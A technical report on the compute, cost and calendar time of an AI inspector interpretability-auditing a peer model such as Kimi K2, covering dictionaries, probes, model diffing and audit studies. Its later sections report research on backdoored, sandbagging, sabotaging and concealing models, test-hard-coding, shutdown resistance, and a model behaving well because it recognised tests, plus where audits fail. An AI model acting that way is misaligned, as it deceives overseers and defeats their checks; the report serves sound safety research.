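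An experiment compared verification with the usual approach of testing the circuit on a few sample images, using four image-recognition networks and about 100 circuits for each. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit on average, but only 10% to 47% of the resulting circuits stayed accurate over the whole range. All the verified circuits stayed accurate, and they were only slightly larger. Verification took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, thousands of times as long as sampling.

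The four networks were tiny, with between 8 and 72 components (neurons or image filters) to choose from. The digit-recognition network had 10,479 weights, and none of the four had more than about 270,000, judging by their layer sizes. Kimi K2 has nearly 4 million times that many. Some checks ran out of time even on these small networks.

The guarantee is also narrow, covering only small changes to three images per circuit. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change, because changing one token can change the meaning completely. An inspector could instead prove that a circuit holds for small changes to a model's activations, but would learn little about how it behaves on prompts unlike the ones the proof started from.

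### Compact proofs

A different approach is to prove a claim about the model's performance on every input, using an understanding of the model to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a transformer that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The model has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 copies, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

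The most direct proof runs the model on all 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. A shorter one relies on how the model does the task. The model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. This can be used to prove that if the model is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated ones that resemble them, so the proof has to check only the simple inputs. A shorter proof also replaces parts of the model with simplified versions and assumes the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out.

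| Proof | Compute | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10^7 FLOP | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs of numbers, with the best approximations | 2.1 × 10^6 FLOP | 70.2% |
| Check only pairs, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2.1 × 10^6 FLOP | 34.9% |

Understanding the model cut the compute needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs guaranteed much less, and some guaranteed almost nothing. More accurate explanations gave better guarantees for the same amount of compute, so the guarantee can be used to measure the quality of an explanation. Ablation and causal scrubbing replace the unexplained parts of a model with zeros or typical values, while a proof has to assume those parts take the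 most harmful values possible.

This worst-case assumption is the main obstacle to larger models. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof guaranteed nothing. Depth should make this worse. Suppose each of Kimi K2's 61 layers adds an unexplained error of size 1. Random errors would partly cancel and come to about 8, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 61, or far more if later layers amplify earlier errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in real networks don't build up like this. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case.

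Even a proof as efficient as the one for three numbers might take too much compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 combinations of three tokens, and running Kimi K2 on all of them would take about 65 times the compute used to train it. Nobody knows whether a proof of this kind exists for a model with MLPs and 61 layers.

### Whether worst-case hardness applies to trained networks

The complexity results cover every possible network, including ones that nobody would train. A common reply is that training may produce networks whose structure lets general methods work well. Similarly, solvers regularly handle large cases of NP-complete problems, and Hadad and colleagues used one to search for the smallest circuits. Simas proved that checking whether a program can do without one input is intractable in general, yet completed the check for the digit classifier because its structure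 was known.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have such a structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests they don't, because current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that fail on new inputs. That evidence concerns methods that look for circuits among neurons and other parts of the model. It applies less strongly to feature dictionaries, which are meant to expose a simpler structure, though nobody has shown that dictionaries make guarantees easier to obtain.

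The reply also assumes that nobody designed the network to be hard to analyse. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network and that no efficient method can detect it, even with full access to the weights. An inspector that distrusts whoever trained its peer therefore also has reason to seek evidence about the training, such as the data and the code.

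## Total compute and calendar time for one model

The steps for Kimi K2 add up to between about 1.3 million and about 1.5 billion H100-hours. The low estimate is somewhat less than the compute used to train the model, and the high estimate is about 900 times the training compute. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of features each layer's dictionary has to hold.

### A low case and a high case

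The low case assumes a billion features in the whole model. Spread over 61 layers, that is 16.4 million per layer, and at 500 training tokens per feature each dictionary needs 8.2 billion tokens. The rule for dictionary training (6 × weights × tokens) then gives:

6 × (2 × 7,168 × 1 billion) × 8.2 billion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 23% of the compute used to train Kimi K2. The high case assumes a billion features in every layer and 500 billion tokens:

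6 × (2 × 7,168 × 61 billion) × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about 870 times the training compute. The table adds the other steps. Its figures are estimates that assume chips run at half their peak speed, except the recording figure, which uses the speed Goodfire measured.

| Step | Assumptions | Low case, H100-hours | High case, H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | One run covers all layers, at 6.3 million tokens per chip-hour | 1,300 | 80,000 |
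| Fitting the dictionaries | One SAE or transcoder per layer, no sparse kernels | 390,000 | 1.46 billion |
| Explaining the features | 17,000 tokens per feature, processed by a copy of Kimi K2 | 600,000 | 37 million |
| Finding what feeds each feature | One backward pass on each of ten 100-token passages | 36,000 | 2.2 million |
| Tracing graphs | 1 million short prompts (low) or 1 billion (high), at most 4,096 nodes each | 15,000 | 15 million |
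| Reading the graphs | 200,000 tokens per graph | 7,000 | 7 million |
| Switching off each feature | Ten 100-token passages per feature | 36,000 | 2.2 million |
| Sampling for rare misbehaviour | 3 billion conversations of 1,000 tokens, each also read by a judge | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.3 million** | **1.5 billion** |
| **Relative to training Kimi K2** | | **0.8 times** | **900 times** |

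Without the limit of 4,096 nodes per graph, tracing with a separate dictionary for each layer would take more than two H100-hours per short prompt.

The low case needs less compute partly because it covers less. A dictionary of 16.4 million live features should have features for about half the concepts that appear once in 16 million tokens. That coverage is only slightly better than that of Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had no feature for about 40% of London's boroughs. The low case would extend that level of coverage from one layer to all 61. It would find far fewer than a billion different concepts, because many concepts persist through several layers and would appear in the dictionary of each.

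Both totals leave out the work that must be redone when a check fails. If a fraction r of the work in each round must be redone, each total grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Redoing a tenth of the work each round adds about 11%, and redoing half doubles the total.

These estimates also leave out the work of explaining attention. *Kimi K2* reports 64 attention heads per layer, or 3,904 in all. A 1,000-token prompt gives each head about 5 billion combinations of features and tokens, or 2 × 10^13 across the model. Scoring them would take perhaps ten seconds on one H100, if each head compares lists of 128 numbers. But no model could read that many scores, and nobody has shown how to choose the ones that matter, so there is no reliable estimate of the compute or time this step needs.

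### Which assumption moves the total most

The high case has 61 times as many features per layer as the low case. Each dictionary is therefore 61 times larger and trains on 61 times as much text, so fitting takes about 3,700 (61²) times as much compute. No other assumption has nearly as large an effect. The table shows how several changes would affect the compute for fitting in the high case.

| Assumption | Change | Compute for fitting |
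|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 100 million instead of 1 billion | 100 times less |
| Features per layer | 15.5 billion, to cover concepts that appear 1,000 times in Kimi K2's training text | 240 times more |
| Tokens per feature | 16,000, as for Gemma Scope's million-feature SAEs, instead of 500 | 32 times more |
| Kind of dictionary | A CLT instead of one dictionary per layer | 16 times more |
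| Chip speed | As far below the rule as the CLT run by Draye and colleagues | 7 times more |
| Sparse kernels | Skip inactive features | 6 times less |
| Switch SAEs | As on GPT-2 small | 10 times less |
| Low precision | 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages | 1.4 times less |

Trial runs could multiply the total compute further. Templeton and colleagues tested a range of dictionary sizes, training lengths and learning rates before choosing the settings for their largest dictionary, and the Gemma Scope project trained about five SAEs for each one it needed.

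The same sweep is some evidence that the compute grows more slowly than the square of the number of features. For each compute budget, Templeton and colleagues looked for the split between features and training steps that gave the lowest loss. As the budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so there was less text per feature. They warn that the trend may change at larger budgets. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so a recipe that minimises it may still give rare features too little text.

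Sparse kernels alone reduce fitting in the high case to about 240 million H100-hours and the total to about 310 million, or 180 times the training compute. If Switch SAEs and low precision also delivered their full savings, fitting would take about 17 million H100-hours and the total would be about 80 million, or 48 times the training compute. The largest item would then be explaining the features, at 37 million. The inspector could cut that to about 3 million by writing one explanation per feature from about 1,500 tokens and not testing the explanations.

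In the low case, explaining takes nearly half of the total, and reducing the compute for dictionaries would save at most 390,000 H100-hours. Prompt length matters more. If the inspector traced a million agent transcripts of 10,000 tokens instead of a million short prompts, tracing alone would take 1.5 million H100-hours, and the total would more than double.

### Whether the analysis can cost less than training

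In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, that this "won't be tenable", and that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

The high case matches their conclusion, even after accounting for the savings researchers have found since. The low case takes less compute than training, but mainly because it assumes a level of coverage that Templeton and colleagues had nearly reached at one layer and considered far from complete.

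Kimi K2 also took little compute to train for its size, which raises the ratio of fitting compute to training compute. Suppose a frontier model has the same number of layers, is twice as wide, and took 10^26 FLOP to train. Fitting a billion features in every layer would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as for Kimi K2. That is 52 times the model's training compute, compared with 870 times for Kimi K2. Sparse kernels would reduce the 52 to about 9.

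Whether the ratio keeps improving as models grow is unsettled. Sharkey and colleagues, in their 2025 review, list the way dictionary costs scale with model size as an open question. The formulas show what the answer depends on. For a model with L layers of width d, M features per layer and T tokens of training text:

- fitting compute grows as L × d × M², if each feature needs a fixed amount of text
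- training compute grows as L × d² × T

A model that is twice as wide and trained on four times as much text takes 16 times as much compute to train. If the inspector keeps the same frequency threshold, M stays the same and fitting compute only doubles, so the ratio of analysis compute to training compute falls by a factor of eight. But the larger model may also learn concepts that are four times as rare. Covering every concept that appeared at least 1,000 times in its training text would require four times as large an M and 32 times as much fitting compute, so the ratio would double.

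Gao and colleagues found that larger GPT-4-family models need larger dictionaries, which suggests that M rises with model size, though they measured accuracy rather than coverage of rare concepts. If an inspector is looking only for mechanisms the peer uses fairly often, the analysis probably takes relatively less compute as models get larger. If it is looking for a backdoor planted in a few thousand documents, the analysis may well take relatively more.

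The compute used in the final training run may also understate how much a developer could devote to the analysis. As the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* states, developers use most of their research compute for other work, chiefly experiments. A company whose experiments use several times the compute of its final run could supply the compute for the low case without much difficulty.

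### Compute supply and prices

Several companies have enough chips for the high case, at least in theory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The last three columns show how long each developer would need for the whole analysis if its chips did nothing else and the work divided perfectly among them.

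| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Low case | High case with sparse kernels | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 45 minutes | 7 days | 36 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 50 minutes | 8 days | 40 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.1 hours | 11 days | 53 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 1.3 hours | 13 days | 64 days |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 2.1 hours | 21 days | 103 days |

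The fleet sizes are medians of wide ranges. Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. This unit also slightly overstates newer chips' capacity for dictionary training. It compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), but dictionary training mostly uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

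No developer would use its whole fleet for the analysis. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so the high case would take all of its research compute for more than two months.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to its *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At 2.5-fold growth a year, quarterly additions would take about seven and a half years to grow 900-fold. But Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, which is faster than the growth in chip supply. An inspector can therefore expect to have more chips each year but also a larger model to analyze.

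*Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a price survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that renting an H100 cost between $1.38 and $11.68 an hour in March 2026.

| Job | H100-hours | Cost at $1.38 an hour | Cost at $11.68 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Kimi K2 | 1.7 million | $2.3 million | $20 million |
| Low case | 1.3 million | $1.8 million | $15 million |
| High case with all the savings | 80 million | $110 million | $930 million |
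| High case with sparse kernels | 310 million | $430 million | $3.6 billion |
| High case | 1.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $18 billion |

Nobody could rent hundreds of thousands of chips at the lowest price, so the larger jobs would probably cost closer to the figures on the right of the table. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

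Whether an inspector should pay depends on what it stands to lose. An AI system about to hand over $1 million has no reason to spend $2 million on an inspection. A company about to let a peer model run its computer network might find the low case worth paying for, and a government handing over a power grid might consider paying for the high case. Templeton and colleagues describe a dictionary as a one-time cost, since anyone can reuse it. A thousand companies that wanted to work with the same peer model could therefore split the cost of one analysis, provided they trusted whoever carried it out.

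### How the work divides between machines

An inspector with 100,000 H100s would have about as much computing power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. If the work divided perfectly, 100,000 H100s would finish the low case in 13 hours, including four hours for fitting. In the high case, fitting would take 20 months, or 100 days with sparse kernels, and the remaining steps would take nearly another month.

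Most of the steps divide almost perfectly across machines, so doubling the number of machines nearly halves the time they take. Each machine can record the activations for one document, explain one feature, trace one graph, or run one test conversation independently of the others.

Fitting a dictionary is different because the training steps have to run one after another. At Gemma Scope's batch size of 4,096 tokens and its step time, the low case takes about 2 million steps per layer, or 25 hours. The layers can train in parallel, but adding chips shortens a layer's training only if it makes each step faster.

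Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the general limit. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n machines, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 5% of a job has to run in sequence, a hundred machines make it about 17 times faster, a thousand make it 19.6 times faster, and no number of machines can make it more than 20 times faster.

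For the low case, it is easier to work in hours. The fitting takes 25 hours and occupies only about 16,000 chips. The other steps come to about 910,000 H100-hours, most of which have to wait for the finished dictionaries:

time ≈ 25 hours + 910,000 ÷ n

With 100,000 chips, the analysis takes about 34 hours, compared with 13 if the work divided perfectly among them. With a million chips, it takes 26 hours, which is only 1.3 times faster.

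In the high case, the steps take about 64 days. That is longer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's fleet would need if the work divided perfectly, so the steps would determine the calendar time even for them. Running all 61 layers at that speed would take about a million H100s without sparse kernels and 160,000 with them.

An inspector with 100,000 H100s would also run short of memory. The billion-feature dictionaries for 61 layers, along with the averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, would take up about 10.5 petabytes, and the H100s have 8 in total. The inspector could train half the layers at a time, but even with sparse kernels the two runs would take at least 64 days each, or 128 days in total. Storing the numbers in fewer bits would let all the layers fit at once.

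Larger batches are the most obvious way to shorten the fitting. Batches with ten times as many tokens would cut the number of steps in the high case to a tenth. Larger batches can waste compute by averaging many similar examples, but this should matter less for rare features. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens appears in only one batch in 244,000, so merging ten batches would almost never bring two of its examples together. The waste would probably be greater for common features, and nobody has tested larger batches on a dictionary this large. If they worked, the steps would take about six days, and the number of chips would again limit how quickly the fitting could finish.

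Communication between chips also limits the speed. Suppose one step takes 40 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 milliseconds of sending data between chips. Doubling the number of chips cuts the arithmetic to 20 milliseconds, but sending data still takes 10, so the step takes 30 milliseconds instead of 25. However many chips the inspector adds, the step never takes less than 10 milliseconds. This slows CLTs most, because each feature's value has to be sent to the chips holding every later layer, which may be why the run by Draye and colleagues was so much slower than the rule predicts.

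If a verification test fails because the dictionary is flawed, fitting a new dictionary adds at least another 25 hours in the low case and 64 days in the high case.

### What an AI's working speed changes

People could not do this analysis themselves in a reasonable time. An older rough estimate put the cost of training an image classifier at $50 and the effort researchers had spent on understanding one at about ten person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, that labour cost about $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much as the training.

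At the same salary, explaining the low case's billion features by hand would cost about $2 billion, and reading its million attribution graphs another $375 million. At the rental prices in the table, Kimi K2 could explain the features for $0.8 million to $7 million and read the graphs for $10,000 to $80,000. On 100,000 H100s, it could read all the graphs in about four minutes.

An AI also saves time when tests have to run one after another. Suppose working out one mechanism takes 30 rounds of tracing a graph, thinking about it and designing a test that depends on the previous result. At three hours per round, a person would need more than two working weeks. An AI that takes one minute to trace the graph and three to read it, think and run the test would finish in two hours. Different copies could work on different mechanisms at the same time.

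Machine speed helps much less in the high case, because people do very little of the work there. Fitting the dictionaries takes 1.46 billion H100-hours whether people or machines run the analysis. Even an inspector that thought instantly and used no compute would save only the compute for explaining features and reading graphs, which is about 3% of the total, or about 14% with sparse kernels.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Agents spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and newer chips have improved memory access more than arithmetic. Having agents explain features and read graphs should therefore become cheaper relative to fitting dictionaries, which is mostly arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of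 ability has also fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level.

OpenAI's researchers are giving more of their work to AI agents. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

Faster research helps an inspector mainly by finding better algorithms. Sparse kernels, Switch SAEs and low precision could together cut the compute for fitting by a factor of about 85, far more than an inspector could gain by waiting a year or two for more chips. AI researchers might find further savings of that size. But savings measured on small dictionaries may not carry over to large ones, so the researchers would have to use compute and time to test new methods on large dictionaries.

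Amdahl's law also applies to research. A reader discussing an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considered a case in which half of research time goes to work other than coding and that work is a strict bottleneck. Faster coding could then at most double output. Similarly, if half the time needed to develop a better dictionary is spent waiting for training runs, an AI that writes code instantly would develop it at most twice as fast.

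AI systems may also not yet be good enough to do all the work unaided. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. The tasks were not interpretability research, and explaining a single feature is much simpler than most office work. Designing a good test for a subtle mechanism is probably harder, and an inspector that quickly designed poor tests would produce many unreliable results.

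### A peer that changes during the analysis

An analysis describes one set of weights, so if the peer's developer updates the model before the analysis ends, the inspector will have a detailed account of a model that is no longer in use.

Developers now replace their models often. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had taken their places. At that pace, a low-case analysis lasting 34 hours would be up to date for about 98% of each version's life. A high-case analysis would take at least 64 days just to fit the dictionaries, so it would finish after the model had been replaced. With 100,000 chips and sparse kernels, the analysis would be about two versions behind.

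More frequent updates would also make the low case impractical. The inspector would need about 8,000 H100s running constantly for a peer that changed every week, and about 54,000 for one that changed every day. Even 54,000 would not be enough in practice, because the training steps for the dictionaries take 25 hours and a new version would arrive every 24. The inspector could refresh its old dictionaries instead of starting again, but it might then miss what the update introduced.

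An AI agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks can behave differently as its notes change, even if its weights stay the same. An earlier analysis would still be accurate about the weights, but its text samples would not include the newer notes, and a feature that was harmless in those samples could play a different role when the model reads the notes.

The simplest solution is for the peer to stop changing. Its developer could agree to keep the same weights for as long as the peer controls something valuable, and the inspector could check that the file in use has the same digital fingerprint as the file it analysed. Computing the fingerprint of a trillion weights takes minutes. It is harder to confirm that the computer answering the inspector's requests is really running that file, particularly if the computer's owner would gain from swapping the model after the inspection. The developer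 also gives up improvements, including security fixes, while the agreement lasts, so a shorter analysis makes the agreement easier to accept.

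## What a partial analysis costs and what it gives up

An inspector that lacks the 1.3 million to 1.5 billion H100-hours needed for a complete analysis can study part of its peer instead. For Kimi K2, partial analyses take from a few seconds of computing to tens of thousands of H100-hours. In tests on models with planted flaws, partial analyses found the flaw in from about an eighth to nine tenths of cases.

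### One layer, or a few features

The simplest way to reduce the compute is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at only one middle layer. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025), early layers mostly process the input and late layers mostly prepare the next token. The middle layers are therefore the most likely to contain abstract concepts. For Kimi K2, an SAE with a million features would take about 24 H100-hours to train, plus 80 to record the activations and 610 to explain the features. Together, that is roughly 0.04% of the compute used to train Kimi K2, and it would cost between $1,000 and $8,400 at March 2026 rental prices. With 34 million features, the total would be about 52,000 H100-hours.

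For about the same compute as the million-feature SAE, the inspector could train four dictionaries of 262,000 features at different depths. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about this size, at a few selected layers, for finding features connected to behavioural traits. The four dictionaries would cover more stages of the computation but miss more rare concepts, and neither choice would show how features interact.

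Since explaining the features takes most of the compute, the inspector could explain only those tied to goals, deception or the model's description of itself. It would ask the peer about its aims, loyalties and instructions, and look at the features active on its answers. If 1,000 such prompts activated 50,000 different features, explaining them would take about 31 H100-hours. The search would miss features that activate only after a trigger phrase, and features whose explanations are wrong but sound harmless.

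A dictionary may also be the wrong tool for this search. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team concludes that SAEs are good at finding things nobody thought to look for. Someone who already knows which concept to study is better off collecting examples of it.

### Linear probes

With such examples, an inspector can train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

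score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations for a token. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that the score is positive on examples of the concept and negative on other text. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. A token with activations (2, 1) scores 2, so the probe classifies it as an example of the concept. A token with activations (0.5, 1) scores −1, so the probe classifies it as other text.

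Running Kimi K2 on 10,000 labelled passages of 100 tokens takes about two minutes on one H100 and produces the activations for probes at all 61 layers. A trained probe adds less than one four-millionth to the compute per token, so the inspector could run it on everything the peer does. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

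Good training examples are harder to get than compute. Nobody has a labelled collection of the peer's secret plans, so the inspector would have to train the probe on staged lies, and it might learn some difference other than deception between those lies and honest text.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran into related problems. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some evaluations. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

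On many tasks, the second team's probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model. They also falsely indicated deception in harmless models that the first team had given odd habits, such as using double negatives. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the game shows how easily someone who expects a probe can make it give wrong results.

### Comparing a model with its base

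If the peer is a fine-tuned version of a model that the inspector already trusts, the inspector can analyse only what the fine-tuning changed, an approach called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested a form of it that takes very little compute in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model answered questions. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned to prefer cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by mentioning "a cozy cat coffee".

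The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to each model. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the models, while the best agent that could only chat had 50 prompts and identified 39%. Computing the activation differences for two models the size of Kimi K2 would take about 13 seconds of H100 time.

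The method works because narrow training leaves an unusually strong trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or nothing to detect. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, every agent failed. A developer could mix in unrelated text to hide an objective, though in some models this also weakened what the training was meant to teach.

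A crosscoder is a more thorough tool. It is a dictionary that learns one set of features for two models at once:

f = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + c)

x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁

x̂₂ = D₂f + b₂

A crosscoder gives each feature a writing direction for each of the two models being compared. The length of the second model's direction, divided by the combined length of both, ranges from 0 to 1. A ratio near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a ratio near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the second model. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, at the middle layer of models with about a billion weights. With the same settings, comparing two versions of Kimi K2 would take about 130 chip-hours, nearly all of it to record activations.

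Crosscoders tend to miss features that only one of the two models has, which are the ones an inspector most wants to find. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that training favours shared features because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models. The paper's remedy is to reserve some features for each model, which also makes it possible to compare models with no common base. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are still not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

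The inspector can also update dictionaries it already has for the base model, as McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma Scope 2. They did the extra training on conversations in which the chat model answered real users' prompts. Because the new dictionary starts as a copy of the old one, the inspector can compare them feature by feature. If the extra training took a tenth of the original tokens, updating the low case's dictionaries would take about 39,000 H100-hours instead of 390,000.

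All of these comparisons are blind to anything harmful that was already in the base model.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such tools. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

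With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, and the model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

Tools that read or changed the activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. SAEs added little overall but helped a lot with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successful runs each.

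Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025, so a more capable one would probably do better.

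Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a similar investigator on a harder task, finding a hidden goal that three of four human teams had found earlier. It succeeded in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data, which suggests that an inspector should ask for the data as well as the weights.

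Audits work better on models that don't hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work but didn't teach them to conceal it. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations for each of these models and each of two harmless ones. A researcher who read the results identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recognised the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them.

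In all these audits, researchers had planted the behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model and be harder to find.

### Explaining one behaviour

After seeing a suspicious behaviour, the inspector may want to know the cause. Nanda's team needed no interpretability tools to investigate a model that resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. They read the model's written reasoning and hypothesised that the model thought it had to finish the task first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance stopped completely.

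Anthropic tested whether reading a model's activations helps an AI agent predict the model's behaviour. Each agent read a conversation and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would change how the model behaved. Some agents could also read the activations with an SAE or one of two newer tools, but none of these agents did better than one that saw only the conversation.

If changing the prompt doesn't settle the question, the inspector can trace attribution graphs, which requires transcoders at every layer. Fitting them for Kimi K2 would take about 100 H100-hours with 262,000 features per layer, or about 15,000 H100-hours with 3.2 million, the smallest size likely to add much beyond the model's own neurons. Each graph of a short prompt then takes about a minute. The graphs would explain the behaviour only on the prompts traced, and they wouldn't explain why attention moved the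 information it did.

### The doubts about complete understanding

Nanda used to hope that researchers would reverse-engineer whole models. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to give highly reliable protection against a superintelligent system. His team gave up on near-complete reverse engineering partly because of superposition, the error dictionaries leave, and self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when a researcher switches one part off.

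He still thinks that partial understanding is valuable as one safeguard among several. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Using one pair of contrasting prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this while understanding very little of the model, and SAEs did no better than the single direction.

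AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and recommends assuming that the mechanistic approach will fail. It compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The article argues that a model that fills terabytes can't be reduced to an explanation that a person could grasp, and that any summary loses the rare cases where the risks are. It also argues that the field has a poor record. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, and their explanation weakened when the task's format changed slightly. The article favors studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which can reveal and alter traits such as honesty.

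The argument about length is weaker for an AI inspector, which can search a billion short explanations and doesn't need one that fits in a person's memory. Nanda's pessimism is about human research, and he says he can't predict what a data centre full of AI researchers might do, such as "inspecting every SAE latent in detail". By this report's estimates, explaining a billion features would take about 600,000 H100-hours, so labour is no longer the obstacle. But more labour doesn't remove the error that dictionaries leave, so Nanda's argument about that error still holds.

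The argument about rare cases is stronger, but it also counts against the article's own proposal. A single direction for honesty is a much shorter summary than a dictionary, so it should leave out more of the exceptions. A general pattern may predict what a model usually does, but unlike in weather forecasting, somebody may have planted the exception on purpose.

### What a peer could hide

When Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025, he suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the 10% or the 1% that they didn't understand. Nanda had said earlier in the interview that finding deceptive AI with moderate reliability would still be very helpful, but that nobody should treat interpretability as enough on its own.

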